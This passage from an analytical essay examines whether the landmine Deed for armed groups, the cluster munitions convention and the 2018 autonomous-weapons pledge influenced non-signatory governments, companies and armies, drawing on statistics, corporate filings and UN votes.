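The rebels in the model gain no reputation by signing. They sign only to get the government to join, and only if they trust it enough to comply. If their own mines are worth 4 to them and the government's restraint is worth 5, they must think the government is at least 80% likely to comply (0.8 × 5 = 4). If the government has already joined, they never sign, because they have nothing left to gain. Yet five groups in Burundi, the Philippines and Turkey signed after their governments had joined. Herr's *Einbindung durch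 Anerkennung* finds that the desire for international recognition was crucial to the SPLM/A's decision, although the SPLM/A denied seeking "undue recognition". Groups probably care about reputation, and they may sign whether or not they expect the government to follow.

Barber's account of Sudan doesn't fit the model either. In the model, the government benefits from the rebels' restraint whether or not it joins, so its decision to follow doesn't depend on trusting them. Barber seems to describe reassurance instead, with officials feeling able to give up mines because their enemy had promised to. A pledge that works through shame could influence any outsider that cares about its reputation, while one that works through reassurance could influence only a rival that was worried about the signatory in particular and believes its promise.

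### How often governments followed

The study covers about twenty countries where Geneva Call was active, from 2000 at the earliest to 2009. Each of its 666 observations pairs one government with one armed group in one year. The figures here come from the manuscript of the article published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in 2018. Peace Science Digest's *Influencing Armed Nonstate Actors to Comply with Humanitarian Norms*, a summary of the published version, reports the same main results without these counts.

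Governments joined the treaty in 3 of the 37 observations (about 8%) in which the group had already signed the Deed, and in 5 of the 151 (about 3%) in which it had not. The manuscript gives 8.8% and 3.4%, which would fit totals of 34 and 146, but the discrepancy hardly affects the comparison. Gleditsch and colleagues conclude that governments are "much more likely to follow suit" once a group has signed.

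There are too few cases to support that. If the eight cases of joining had been spread at random across the 188 observations, three or more would have fallen after a group's signature about 19% of the time. The three are also not independent, because by 2009 only two governments, Sudan and Iraq, had joined after a group they faced had signed. Two Kurdish groups had signed in Iraq, so Iraq's single decision to join probably accounts for two of the three observations.

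Iraq is also a poor example of a government responding to its enemy. The two groups signed in August 2002, when they ran the Kurdish north and Saddam Hussein ruled in Baghdad. After his fall they became part of the national authorities and, according to Geneva Call, encouraged the new government to join the treaty, which it did in 2007. The pledge had a real effect, but the signatories influenced Iraq from inside its government and did not have to persuade a hostile government that had declined to join. That leaves Sudan as the only case that fits the model.

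In many more cases the government did not follow. The manuscript lists 41 signatory groups, of which 36 signed before their government joined the treaty. In 2009, 33 of those 36 still faced a government outside it. Of those 33, seventeen were in Somalia, which barely had a functioning state, and another fifteen were in Myanmar, India and Iran, which are all still outside the treaty in 2026.

Gleditsch and colleagues also tested whether governments became more likely to join as the treaty gained members, as a norm cascade would predict. They found no detectable effect in their models of the decision to join, but a clear positive effect in a more complex model that jointly estimates both sides' decisions and mine use. This mixed evidence comes from late in the treaty's life, since Sudan was already the 140th country to join. Most of the governments in these data had not joined during an earlier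 cascade, and they did not obviously respond to the number of members. Democracies, which should worry more about reputation at home, were no more likely to join than other states.

One result seems to support the idea that a rebel pledge makes it easier for a government to join the Mine Ban Treaty. Before the rebels signed, governments that had used mines were less likely to join than those that had not, but afterwards there was no detectable difference. Peace Science Digest suggests that the rebels' signature may have eased governments' military worries. However, the model for governments whose opponents had signed has only eight observations, so it could detect only a very large effect.

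### Mine use after signing

Joining a treaty does not necessarily change behavior, so Gleditsch and colleagues also examined who went on using mines. They first ran a simple model that compares signatories with non-signatories, then a joint model that allows for the possibility that the same unmeasured traits affect both signing and mine use. A negative number in the table means mine use was less likely. Standard errors are in brackets, and an estimate whose magnitude is less than about twice its standard error could easily be due to chance.

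| Effect | Simple model | Joint model |
|---|---|---|
| Government's treaty membership on its own mine use | −0.65 (0.23) | −0.55 (0.44) |
| Group's pledge on its own mine use | 0.04 (0.31) | −1.02 (0.47) |
| Group's pledge on the government's mine use | 0.28 (0.33) | −0.19 (0.44) |
| Government's treaty membership on the group's mine use | 0.51 (0.14) | 0.80 (0.34) |

The treaty's effect on governments becomes uncertain once Gleditsch and colleagues account for who signs, though they say it disappears. The estimate changes little, from −0.65 to −0.55 in the joint model, but its standard error nearly doubles, so the result is compatible with no effect and also with a large one. In a 2011 draft, they had reported that governments in the treaty were *more* likely to keep using mines after this correction, so the result is evidently sensitive to how they set up the model.

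For the armed groups, the correction works in the opposite direction. Groups that had signed used mines about as often as groups that had not, and the pledge appears to restrain them only in the joint model. This could happen if the groups most inclined to use mines were also the most likely to sign, which may well be true because Geneva Call mainly approaches groups that have used mines. Signatories that now use mines about as often as other groups may therefore have reduced their use a great deal. But the raw comparison doesn't show this effect, so its credibility depends on the statistical model.

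The last two rows matter most for how a pledge affects those who have not made it. A group's pledge had no detectable effect on whether the government it was fighting used mines. When a government joined the treaty, the group fighting it was more likely to use mines. Rebels may have been exploiting the government's restraint, but governments may also have joined during wars in which rebels already relied on mines.

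Governments used mines less as more countries joined the treaty, even after controlling for whether each government had joined. This could be spillover from the growing norm. But membership rose steadily over these years, so anything else that gradually reduced mine use would produce the same pattern.

The study's measure of mine use also counts improvised explosive devices, including the remote-controlled bombs that the Deed allows. When Turkey accused the Kurdish PKK of breaking its pledge in 2007, Geneva Call concluded from local sources that remote-controlled bombs had caused most of the explosions. The data would show no change for a group that switched from mines to such bombs, so the study may understate how far some groups kept their pledges.

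## Cluster munitions: states and manufacturers outside the 2008 convention

A cluster munition is a bomb, shell, rocket or missile that opens in the air and scatters smaller explosives, called submunitions, over a wide area. Many fail to explode on landing and can kill people years later, as landmines do. In late 2006 Norway and other governments started work on a ban outside the usual UN forum, as Canada had done for mines ten years earlier. They adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in Dublin in May 2008, and it took effect in August 2010. It bans the use, production, transfer and stockpiling of the weapons.

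By September 2026 the convention had 112 parties and 12 further signatories that had not ratified it, according to the Cluster Munition Coalition (2026), which campaigns for the ban. The other 73 of the world's 197 states, including the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel, had neither signed nor joined. Rebels can improvise landmines, but cluster munitions usually come from arms manufacturers, so the convention could also affect outsiders through the companies that supply them and those companies' investors.

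### Users and producers outside the convention

The Cluster Munition Coalition has not confirmed any use of cluster munitions by a party to the convention since 2008. Five states outside the convention used them between mid-2025 and mid-2026: Russia and Ukraine in their war, Myanmar in its civil war, Thailand against Cambodia, and Iran repeatedly against Israel. Human Rights Watch (2026) reports evidence of production over the same period in nine countries outside the convention: China, India, Israel, Myanmar, North Korea, Poland, Romania, Russia and South Korea. Cluster munitions were also used in northern Mali in May 2026. Mali is a party, but investigators could not confirm who used them.

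This contrast does not show that the convention caused the parties' restraint, because most parties had never used cluster munitions before joining. The Cluster Munition Coalition's *Cluster Munition Monitor 2025* lists about two dozen governments that have used the weapons since 1945, and only seven of them are now parties: Colombia, France, Iraq, the Netherlands, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom. Most states outside the convention have never used them either. The five recent users make up about 7% of those states, and all five were in armed conflicts at the time. A fair test would compare these five with parties that had fought similar wars, but hardly any party has faced a war like Ukraine's.

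Britain and the United States make a closer comparison. The National (2026) reports that together they used nearly 13,000 cluster munitions in Iraq in 2003. Only Britain later joined the convention. Yet Jacobs and Houlahan (2026), in *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on Cluster Munitions Purchase*, also date the last American use in combat to 2003, apart from a single strike in Yemen in 2009. The Cluster Munition Coalition could not verify allegations that Israel, the United States or both used the weapons in Iran in 2026. The two countries' records of use therefore look almost the same. The convention may have restrained both, or neither may have fought a war since then in which it wanted cluster munitions.

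The two countries differ much more in their stocks. Britain destroyed over 190,000 cluster munitions, while the United States reported in 2011 that it still had more than six million. In all, 42 parties have destroyed 1.49 million cluster munitions containing 179 million submunitions. Destroying stocks is better evidence that the convention changed its parties' behavior, because a government that merely saw no present use for the weapons could have left them in storage.

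Public support for the ban again does not reliably predict how states outside the convention act. Thailand and China are among about twenty such states that regularly vote for the yearly UN resolution supporting the ban, according to the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *Draft Review Document on the implementation of the Lausanne Action Plan* (2026). Thailand nevertheless used cluster munitions in July 2025, and China is one of the nine countries with evidence of new production.

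The Cluster Munition Coalition (2025) argues that the stigma has influenced states outside the convention, citing protests by Israel and Cambodia at the alleged use of cluster munitions against them. These protests are weak evidence, because a state under attack has reason to complain about the weapon whatever it thinks of the ban. Israel's military made its complaint in June 2025, and three months later an Israeli state-owned company signed a contract to produce cluster munitions. Myanmar's reaction is somewhat better evidence. It denied that its bombs met the convention's definition of a cluster munition, so it evidently saw some disadvantage in admitting that they did.

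### Why Textron stopped

Eighteen countries have given up producing cluster munitions, and Argentina is the only one of them outside the convention. Some companies in countries that stayed out have stopped anyway. Singapore's only manufacturer, ST Engineering, announced its exit in 2015. Textron, the last manufacturer in the United States, followed in 2016.

Textron made the Sensor Fuzed Weapon, an air-dropped cluster bomb. Textron's *Form 8-K* (2016), a filing with the US financial regulator, gives commercial reasons for discontinuing it. Orders had fallen, and the weapon had long relied on foreign sales, which needed approval from both the administration and Congress. "The current political environment has made it difficult to obtain these approvals," the company wrote. The filing did not mention investors, the convention or harm to civilians. Textron was still promoting the weapon in its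 fact book for 2015, so it does not seem to have planned the exit on principle.

The convention could still have contributed to the fall in orders. The US government last budgeted money for new cluster munitions in 2007, before the convention, which left exports as the main market. The *Monitor* names 30 countries that received American cluster munitions. Fourteen of them are now parties and can no longer buy any, although they might not have wanted Textron's weapon.

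The political difficulty is harder to trace to the convention. Congress had renewed a moratorium on cluster munition exports every year since 2009, but Textron had kept relying on foreign sales, so the moratorium alone does not explain why the company stopped in 2016. A Saudi-led alliance had been using cluster munitions in Yemen since 2015, which probably made further sales harder to defend in Washington. If so, stigma affected Textron through its own government's export decisions.

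Investors also put pressure on manufacturers. By August 2016 ten parties had passed laws against investing in cluster munitions, starting with Belgium in 2007, and Italy became the eleventh in 2021. Government pension funds in seven countries, including Norway, Sweden and Australia, had at some point sold or banned at least some holdings in the manufacturers. An investor that objects to one product usually has to sell its shares in the whole company. Textron, which also makes armored vehicles and aircraft engines, could avoid that at little cost by giving up one slow-selling weapon.

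The *Monitor* says that Textron, ST Engineering and several other companies stopped making cluster munitions partly because financial institutions were asking about prohibited weapons. ST Engineering's president told PAX, a Dutch peace organisation, that frequent questions from investors were one reason for the company's decision. Textron gave a different explanation in a regulatory filing, which did not mention such pressure. A company might prefer to leave that out of a filing, so the omission does not rule out investor pressure, but the loss of orders would have been reason enough to stop.

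### Elbit's exit and the Tomer contract

The Israeli case is better evidence that investors can change what a manufacturer outside the convention produces. IMI Systems, Israel's last known manufacturer of cluster munitions, promised a less harmful weapon after international criticism of Israel's use of them in Lebanon in 2006. It developed an artillery shell called the M999, which the American military began testing in 2017. In late 2018 Elbit Systems, a privately owned Israeli arms company, bought IMI. Elbit cancelled the M999 after a backlash from investors in countries that had signed the convention, according to The Intercept's *Pentagon Inks Massive $200 Million Deal to Buy Controversial Cluster Weapons* (2026).

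By January 2019 Elbit was publicly denying that it made cluster bombs, in a dispute with the British bank HSBC. In October 2020 the company told PAX by email that it had stopped producing and selling the M999 and "all other munitions that are prohibited under the Convention on Cluster Munitions". Elbit was using the convention to decide what to sell, even though its home country, Israel, had never accepted it. Falling demand is a less likely explanation for Elbit's decision than for Textron's, because the M999 had a potential customer.

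The 2020 statement came from Elbit and did not commit the Israeli government, although the Cluster Munition Coalition describes it as an announcement by Israel. In 2018 the government had set up a state-owned arms company, Tomer, which has no rule against making cluster munitions. The US Army adopted the M999 design and renamed it the XM1208. On 30 September 2025, without open competition, the Pentagon awarded Tomer a three-year contract to produce it. The initial purchase is worth $210 million, more than Tomer's total sales of $173 million in 2025, and the contract allows orders of up to $829.1 million. Each shell scatters nine submunitions, each of which explodes into about 1,200 tungsten fragments.

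Elbit and Tomer are in the same country and have both been involved with the same weapon, but investors have much more influence over Elbit. The state owns Tomer and receives half its profit, so a Dutch or Norwegian fund has no shares to sell. Elbit gave up the design and Tomer took it on, as one would expect if investor pressure had caused Elbit's exit. The comparison is imperfect because the contract also came after the war in Ukraine had renewed interest in artillery. In addition, a 2024 US Army publication still lists Elbit as a production partner for the XM1208. If the listing is accurate, Elbit's exit was less complete than it claimed. Elbit did not respond when The Intercept asked about the listing.

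Investor pressure therefore seems to have interrupted Israeli production for several years without ending it. The pressure might have achieved more if every company able to make the weapon had depended on private investors.

### American promises and transfers

The shell that the Pentagon ordered from Tomer is partly a result of American policy on cluster munitions. In 2008, instead of signing the convention, the United States promised to stop using its older, failure-prone cluster munitions by the end of 2018 and to develop new ones that would leave fewer than 1% of their submunitions unexploded.

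The timing suggests that the convention influenced this policy. The United States took no part in the negotiations, but State Department cables released by WikiLeaks show that it repeatedly tried to influence what other governments put in the draft, especially on joint military operations and American stocks abroad. It evidently expected the ban to affect it even though it did not intend to join. But it also had practical reasons to want more reliable weapons, since unexploded submunitions endanger American troops. And the policy aimed only for a lower failure rate, not the convention's goal of eliminating the weapons.

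In 2017, about a year before the deadline, the Pentagon withdrew the promise and allowed its forces to keep using the old munitions until they had enough safer ones. Replacements had been slow to develop, so keeping the promise would have meant giving up the old munitions without enough substitutes. Until then, the policy had required no sacrifice, because the United States had hardly used cluster munitions since 2003.

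The Army says the XM1208 complies with its cluster munition policy, and its designers aimed for a failure rate below 1%. Test results have understated failures in combat before. The manufacturer of an earlier Israeli submunition, the M85, advertised a hazardous failure rate below 0.1%, but researchers who examined strikes in Lebanon found that about 10% had failed to explode.

The United States also set aside its restraint on transfers when a war created demand. Between July 2023 and October 2024, the Biden administration announced at least seven transfers of cluster munitions to Ukraine, including artillery shells and long-range missiles. It bypassed the export moratorium under a law that allows exceptions for assistance the president considers vital to US security, according to Human Rights Watch's *Türkiye Seeks to Transfer US Cluster Munitions to Ukraine* (2026). The Pentagon said that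 fewer than 2.35% of the shells' submunitions failed to explode, but kept the test data secret. Older data put the rate at 6–14%. Even the Pentagon's figure was more than twice the limit the United States had set for new weapons in 2008.

Ukraine had reportedly been using cluster munitions since March 2022, before American deliveries added to that use. In July 2025 a House committee voted 42 to 15 against an amendment that would have blocked funding for further transfers. That December the United States voted for the first time against the UN resolution supporting the convention, alongside Russia, according to Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026). The Pentagon had lifted its geographic limits on landmines the same month.

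### Allies inside the convention

Of NATO's 32 members, 23 are parties to the convention, so the United States depends heavily on allies that have accepted the ban. Parties must not help anyone do what the convention prohibits, and they must discourage states outside it from using cluster munitions. However, Article 21 allows parties to join military operations with outside states that might use these weapons. Leaders of at least 22 countries, including Germany, Britain and Canada, expressed concern about the American transfers to Ukraine, but the transfers continued.

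Germany could have done more than express concern, because some of the shells came from a US Army depot at Miesau, in the west of the country. In July 2024 the German broadcaster NDR reported that the Americans had been moving them across Germany and Poland since summer 2023. At least 34 parties and signatories say the convention prohibits both such transit and foreign stocks on a party's territory. Seven parties, including Britain, Canada and Japan, say it does not. The *Monitor* lists Germany in neither group. If the report is accurate, the ban did not stop the United States from supplying the weapon through the territory of a party that could have objected.

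Allies may have had more influence in 2010, when the United States removed its cluster munitions from Norway and Britain. Norway considers foreign stocks illegal under the convention but Britain does not, so the withdrawal did not depend on the host country holding that view. The removal was also a modest concession, because the United States could store the weapons elsewhere. It may still keep some in other parties to the convention, including Italy, Japan and Spain. Some allies (Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan and Lithuania) have also weakened the stigma by citing Article 21 to argue against an unequivocal condemnation of new use.

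A larger transfer to Ukraine will test another party, Bulgaria. In August 2026 the State Department notified Congress that it was prepared to let Türkiye pass on old cluster munitions of American design. The shells, rockets and missiles hold slightly more than 10 million submunitions:

8,460,000 + 1,625,456 + 66,500 = 10,151,956

The notice in the Congressional Record (2026) says that Türkiye wants to reduce its inventory of older weapons and that Ukraine wants more firepower against the Russian invasion. It names a Bulgarian company, VTIC International, among the intermediaries. Bulgaria is one of the parties that regard transit as illegal. The notice does not say whether the weapons would cross Bulgarian territory, but the company's involvement at least raises the question of prohibited assistance.

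Neither Türkiye nor the United States is a party to the convention, so it does not prohibit the deal. But in 2021 Türkiye told the convention's president that it had not transferred cluster munitions since 2005 and did not intend to. Its plan to sell them shows that a state may not keep to such a statement once it has a buyer.

Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine purchases 70 ATACMS missiles from Türkiye* (2026) reported that Congress had 15 days to block the transfer, but both chambers had to pass a resolution to do so and both were in recess. Later that month, Ukraine's ambassador in Ankara said negotiations were continuing, according to bne IntelliNews' *Ankara ‘incompetence’ exposes sensitive US arms sale to Ukraine*. The weapons may therefore not have reached Ukraine, but the deal shows what the two governments were willing to do.

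### Lithuania's withdrawal

Lithuania decided in July 2024 to leave the convention, and its withdrawal took effect on 6 March 2025. It was the first state to leave a humanitarian treaty banning a whole class of weapons. Lithuania had seemed a firm supporter of the ban, and in 2015 it was the lead co-sponsor of the first UN resolution supporting it. But it had never used, produced or stockpiled cluster munitions, so it had none to give up.

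In its formal notice, Lithuania said that it now needed cluster munitions for defence and deterrence, and that Russia was using them widely in Ukraine. As with the later landmine withdrawals, a member changed its policy partly because of what an outsider did. Lithuania also complained that no other state in its region had followed its example by joining; Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland had all stayed out. This is unusually direct evidence on spillover, because a government that had made the commitment said its example had failed to persuade its neighbours. But Lithuania was also justifying its own exit, and one small country's example is a weak test of whether the whole convention influenced the region.

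More than 47 states, the UN Secretary-General and 101 Nobel laureates expressed regret or concern about Lithuania's withdrawal. In September 2024, four days after Lithuania submitted its notice, the convention's parties opened a meeting that Lithuania did not attend. They urged it to reconsider and offered talks, but acknowledged in their report that it was exercising its national sovereignty. The criticism did not change Lithuania's decision. Within a month of the withdrawal taking effect, Lithuania and four other EU members had announced that they would leave the landmine treaty.

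The criticism may have helped discourage other parties from leaving the cluster munitions convention, but the states most likely to follow Lithuania were its neighbours, which had never joined. By September 2026 no other party had withdrawn, and Vanuatu had joined, bringing the number of parties back to 112.

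## The 2018 pledge against lethal autonomous weapons

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on risks from advanced technology, announced the best-known pledge on autonomous weapons on 18 July 2018 at an AI conference in Stockholm. The pledge lacks the legal force of the treaties banning landmines and cluster munitions, and the inspections that come with Geneva Call's pledge for armed groups.

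### The promise and its signatories

Signatories of the Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018) promise not to develop, make, trade or use lethal autonomous weapons, or support others who do. They object morally to machines deciding to kill, because it may then be impossible to hold anyone responsible, and they warn that such weapons could start an arms race that governments lack the means to manage. They also call on governments to adopt laws against the weapons, and explain that they are making their own promise because such laws do not exist, so they evidently saw the pledge partly as a stopgap.

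More than 160 companies and organisations from 36 countries and 2,400 individuals had signed the pledge by its launch, according to a Future of Life Institute press release (2018). The total has since reached 5,218 signatures. Google DeepMind signed, as did its co-founder Demis Hassabis, Elon Musk, and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Open Forum's *Tech leaders sign global pledge against autonomous weapons* also names Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research. Some of these people had earlier signed letters urging the United Nations to consider regulation. The pledge was their first promise not to develop the weapons themselves, according to DSIAC's *Elon Musk, Google DeepMind Founders, and Others Sign Pledge* (2018), a notice from a US defence information service.

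Several of the organisations the institute singled out, such as University College London and the Swedish AI Society, were never likely to make weapons. Clearpath Robotics, a Canadian maker of mobile robots, had more to give up, but it had already promised in 2014 not to build killer robots. The selection effect is therefore strong, so good behavior by most signatories would be almost no evidence that the pledge works.

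The pledge also does not properly define the weapons it covers, describing them only in passing as selecting and engaging targets without human intervention. That description clearly includes a drone that searches an area and attacks whatever its software classes as a tank. It is less clear whether the pledge covers a drone whose operator picks the tank and leaves the final approach to the software, or a company that sells a general-purpose AI model to an army. Governments also found the weapons hard to define. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that it took until September 2026 for 128 countries to agree on a text defining them. The pledge's signatories do not have to report on their actions, and it has no monitor to check them.

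### Arms companies and armies outside the pledge

The non-signatories that matter most are armed forces and the companies that sell AI to them. The signatories invited all technology companies to join them, so American companies that existed in 2018, such as Palantir, Shield AI and Anduril, count as decliners. An open invitation on a website is a weak offer, though, and some companies may have ignored it without considering the pledge. Helsing, a German maker of attack drones, and the AI developer Anthropic were both founded in 2021, so they count as never having been asked. The signatories wanted governments to make laws rather than sign the pledge, so defence ministries are not really decliners either, although some governments did reject such laws in the UN talks.

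Weapons that select their own targets existed before the pledge. Since the 1990s, Israel Aerospace Industries has sold the Harpy, which circles over an area, detects radar signals and dives on their source without further orders. Since 2018, companies have begun trying to build weapons that use cameras and image recognition to select and attack vehicles and people.

There is some evidence of such use in war, but it is weaker than the headlines suggest. A UN panel of experts reported in March 2021 that forces fighting for Libya's government had used Turkish Kargu-2 drones in 2020, programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not document any strike in which a drone chose its own target, and the manufacturer, STM, said that a human operator has to give the order. In October 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker told *New Scientist* that its Scout drone had carried out small-scale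 attacks on its own. Ukrainian military intelligence has described a Russian drone, the V2U, that finds and selects targets with an onboard computer. Neither account is independent, since Saker had a product to sell and Ukraine was describing an enemy's weapon. But both are specific, and *Geo News*, in an AFP report, states flatly that countries are already using weapons that can select and attack targets by themselves.

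Most drones that companies advertise as autonomous are only partly autonomous. Anduril introduced the Bolt-M in October 2024, and Helsing introduced the HX-2 two months later. Both companies say that a person chooses the target and that the software can then complete the attack if jamming cuts the radio link. News coverage often fails to make this distinction. Inter Press Service's *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (2026) introduces drones in Ukraine and Sudan as autonomous weapons, although human pilots steer most drones in those wars.

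Purchases still grew quickly. The Pentagon announced its Replicator programme in August 2023, aiming to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, and Helsing said in February 2025 that it would make 6,000 HX-2 drones for Ukraine. The war in Ukraine explains this growth better than the pledge does. Both armies jam radio signals heavily, so a drone that can finish its attack without a pilot is more useful there.

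There is no well-known case of a non-signatory citing the pledge as a reason for restraint. Companies that keep a person involved have other reasons to do so. The Pentagon is the world's largest military buyer, and its 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, which predates the pledge, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

### Google's weapons exclusion

Even if the pledge did not restrain outsiders, it might have restrained the companies to which its signatories belong. The most important of these is Google, which did not sign, although its subsidiary Google DeepMind did. In June 2018, after employees protested against its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, Google published its own principles, which ruled out AI for weapons. This exclusion was broader than the pledge because it also covered weapons under human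 control.

Google removed the exclusion on 4 February 2025. Hassabis, who had signed the pledge, announced the new principles in a blog post with James Manyika, another Google executive. They cited global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead and that companies and governments should work together on national security. The pledge concerns only autonomous weapons, so removing the exclusion did not itself break it. But the removal shows that Hassabis's signature did not keep the wider company from loosening its own restrictions.

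Google's known military sales since then are mostly of general-purpose AI. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it a contract worth up to $200 million, and gave similar ones to Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. In December 2025 the Pentagon made Google's Gemini the first model on GenAI.mil, a platform that helps its roughly three million staff with tasks such as research and drafting. In April 2026 *The Information* reported that Google had also agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for classified work, for any lawful purpose. Under the reported terms, the models should not be used for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Google has no veto over military decisions.

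None of this is an autonomous weapon, so there is no evidence that Google DeepMind has broken its promise, but there is also no way to show that it has kept it. Signatories promised not to "support" the development of such weapons. Whether a general-purpose model on a classified network supports that development depends on what the Pentagon uses it for, which outsiders cannot see.

Musk signed as an individual, and his companies have moved closer to the work the pledge rules out. Bloomberg reported in February 2026 that SpaceX and xAI had entered a Pentagon contest to develop software that turns spoken orders into the movements of drone swarms. Whether the pledge covers this work depends on whether a human picks the targets. The pledge has no procedure for deciding that, and no one can require Musk to answer the question.

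### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The most prominent case of restraint came from a company that had not signed the pledge. The Pentagon was already using Anthropic's models on its classified networks when its head, Pete Hegseth, ordered in January 2026 that AI contracts allow any lawful use. Anthropic wanted to keep two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth gave it until 27 February to drop them.

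Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused in a public statement the day before the deadline. He wrote that today's most capable AI systems are not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, and that using them this way would endanger American troops and civilians. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with other military contractors. Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

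Anthropic made a sacrifice by holding back, but the pledge does not seem to be the reason it did. Amodei's statement does not mention the pledge, and his reasoning conflicts with it, because the signatories hold that a machine should never decide to kill, while Anthropic holds only that it should not do so yet. He praised partially autonomous weapons, said that fully autonomous ones may one day be critical for national defence, and said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make them more reliable. A signatory could not have made that offer, since it had promised not to take part in developing such weapons.

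The 2018 campaign may still have had an indirect influence by helping to lead AI researchers to expect their employers to have limits on autonomous weapons. Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI publicly backed Anthropic's two exceptions. But Google's employees had protested against Project Maven before the pledge existed, so the pledge may be a product of that expectation as much as a cause of it.

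Rival suppliers accepted looser terms. xAI agreed to the Pentagon's standard of any lawful use. OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work within hours of Trump's order. The company said it shared Anthropic's objection to directing autonomous weapons, and it published part of the contract. Under those terms, the Pentagon may use the models for all lawful purposes, but not to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. This limit is weaker than it appears, because the Pentagon can change its policy, and its current directive permits autonomous weapons that pass a senior review. OpenAI also argued that its models would run only in the cloud and so could not steer a weapon that must work without a connection.

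The result resembles what happened when Elbit gave up its cluster shell and the state-owned company Tomer took over the design. One supplier refused, but the buyer still got the product. The refusal may have had some effect on the terms, since OpenAI might not have sought or published a clause on autonomous weapons without the dispute. If so, the influence came from a competitor's public refusal, not from a signed pledge.

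### The robot makers' letter

In October 2022 six robot makers, led by Boston Dynamics, made a narrower promise in a public letter. They would not arm their general-purpose robots, such as four-legged "robot dogs", or help others to do so, and they would review customers' plans where possible. They did not object to existing technologies that governments use to defend themselves. The other signatories were Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Open Robotics, the Chinese company Unitree, and Clearpath, which had also signed the 2018 pledge.

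The letter was partly a reaction to Ghost Robotics, an American competitor that had shown a robot dog carrying a rifle at a US Army trade show in October 2021. Ghost Robotics did not sign, and its robots continued to carry guns. In 2024, US Marine special operations forces tested its dogs with a weapon system from another company, Onyx Industries, and the Army sent one with a rifle turret to the Middle East for tests. These robots are what the signatories promised not to make, though they may not be autonomous weapons, since Onyx says a person decides whether its system fires.

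Ghost Robotics did not suffer in the market either. The South Korean arms company LIG Nex1 bought a majority stake in it in 2024. Investors who opposed cluster munitions had helped push Elbit out of that business, but laws and a treaty supported their position. An arms company looking for an armed robot had no reason to care about a letter from Ghost's competitors.

The letter's signatories could not fully control how their products were used either. In May 2024, Chinese troops on an exercise in Cambodia displayed a rifle-carrying robot dog that looked like a Unitree model. Unitree has denied selling to the Chinese military, but even if that is true, anyone can buy a robot dog from a dealer and attach a gun to it.

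### The case that the pledge works through a treaty

At the pledge's launch, the Future of Life Institute (2018) said that signatories hoped to encourage lawmakers to reach an international agreement. Campaigners never expected the pledge to change arms companies by example alone. On this view, AI experts who refuse to build a weapon make it easier for governments to ban it, and the ban then changes what armies buy. If the pledge had advanced the treaty talks, its lack of direct influence on Anduril or Ghost Robotics would not count against it.

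Those talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the forum that supporters of the landmine and cluster munition bans had bypassed. Governments first discussed autonomous weapons there in May 2014, four years before the pledge. In July 2018, 26 countries at the talks supported some kind of ban, according to the World Economic Forum's *These tech leaders have signed a pledge against killer robots* (2018). They included China, although it wanted to ban only the weapons' use, not their development. The pledge's web page later listed 30 such countries and described their support as independent of the pledge.

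Support then grew. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that were ready to negotiate on the basis of a draft text. A year later more than 70 accepted the draft as a basis, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), by the monitoring project Automated Decision Research. By November 2026 the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. That is about half of the world's states, well above the third at which norms tend to reach a tipping point by Finnemore and Sikkink's rule of thumb. But this comparison overstates support for the norm, because being open to negotiations is a much smaller step than adopting a ban.

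It is hard to tell how much the pledge contributed to this growth. Most of the recorded increase came long after 2018, by which time the war in Ukraine had made the weapons a visible problem and the UN Secretary-General and the Red Cross were calling for a treaty. The pledge could have taken seven years to have an effect, but by then there were many other causes.

The UN General Assembly's votes are less encouraging. Since 2023 its members have voted every year on a resolution about autonomous weapons, first in the Assembly's disarmament committee:

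| Committee vote | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 |

In 2026, 163 states voted in favor, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Support was therefore almost universal from the start and has hardly changed, partly because the resolutions require little. The 2025 text called for further work on the draft "with a view to future negotiations", and Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) criticised it for not reflecting most countries' wish to start negotiating urgently.

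The individual votes of the large military powers are more informative. In 2023, Russia and India voted against the First Committee's draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons, China and Israel abstained, and the United States did neither, according to CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*. When the full Assembly voted in December 2024, only Belarus, North Korea and Russia were opposed, according to the United Nations' *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military Domain*. A year later the United States and Israel joined the opponents in a vote of 164 to 6 with 7 abstentions, as the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) reports. China abstained again, and Argentina and Nicaragua also abstained. All three were on the pledge page's list of countries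 that supported a ban.

So two of the most important outsiders moved away from the norm while the campaign for it was growing. The most likely explanation for the US shift is the change of president in January 2025. India seems to have moved toward the norm, since by 2025 it was no longer among the countries opposing or abstaining. But in September 2026 Lex International, a group that funds work on the issue, still named India among the main opponents of treaty negotiations, along with the United States, Russia and Israel. As with landmines, a government's vote at the UN is a poor guide to what obligations it will accept.

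### The 2026 review conference

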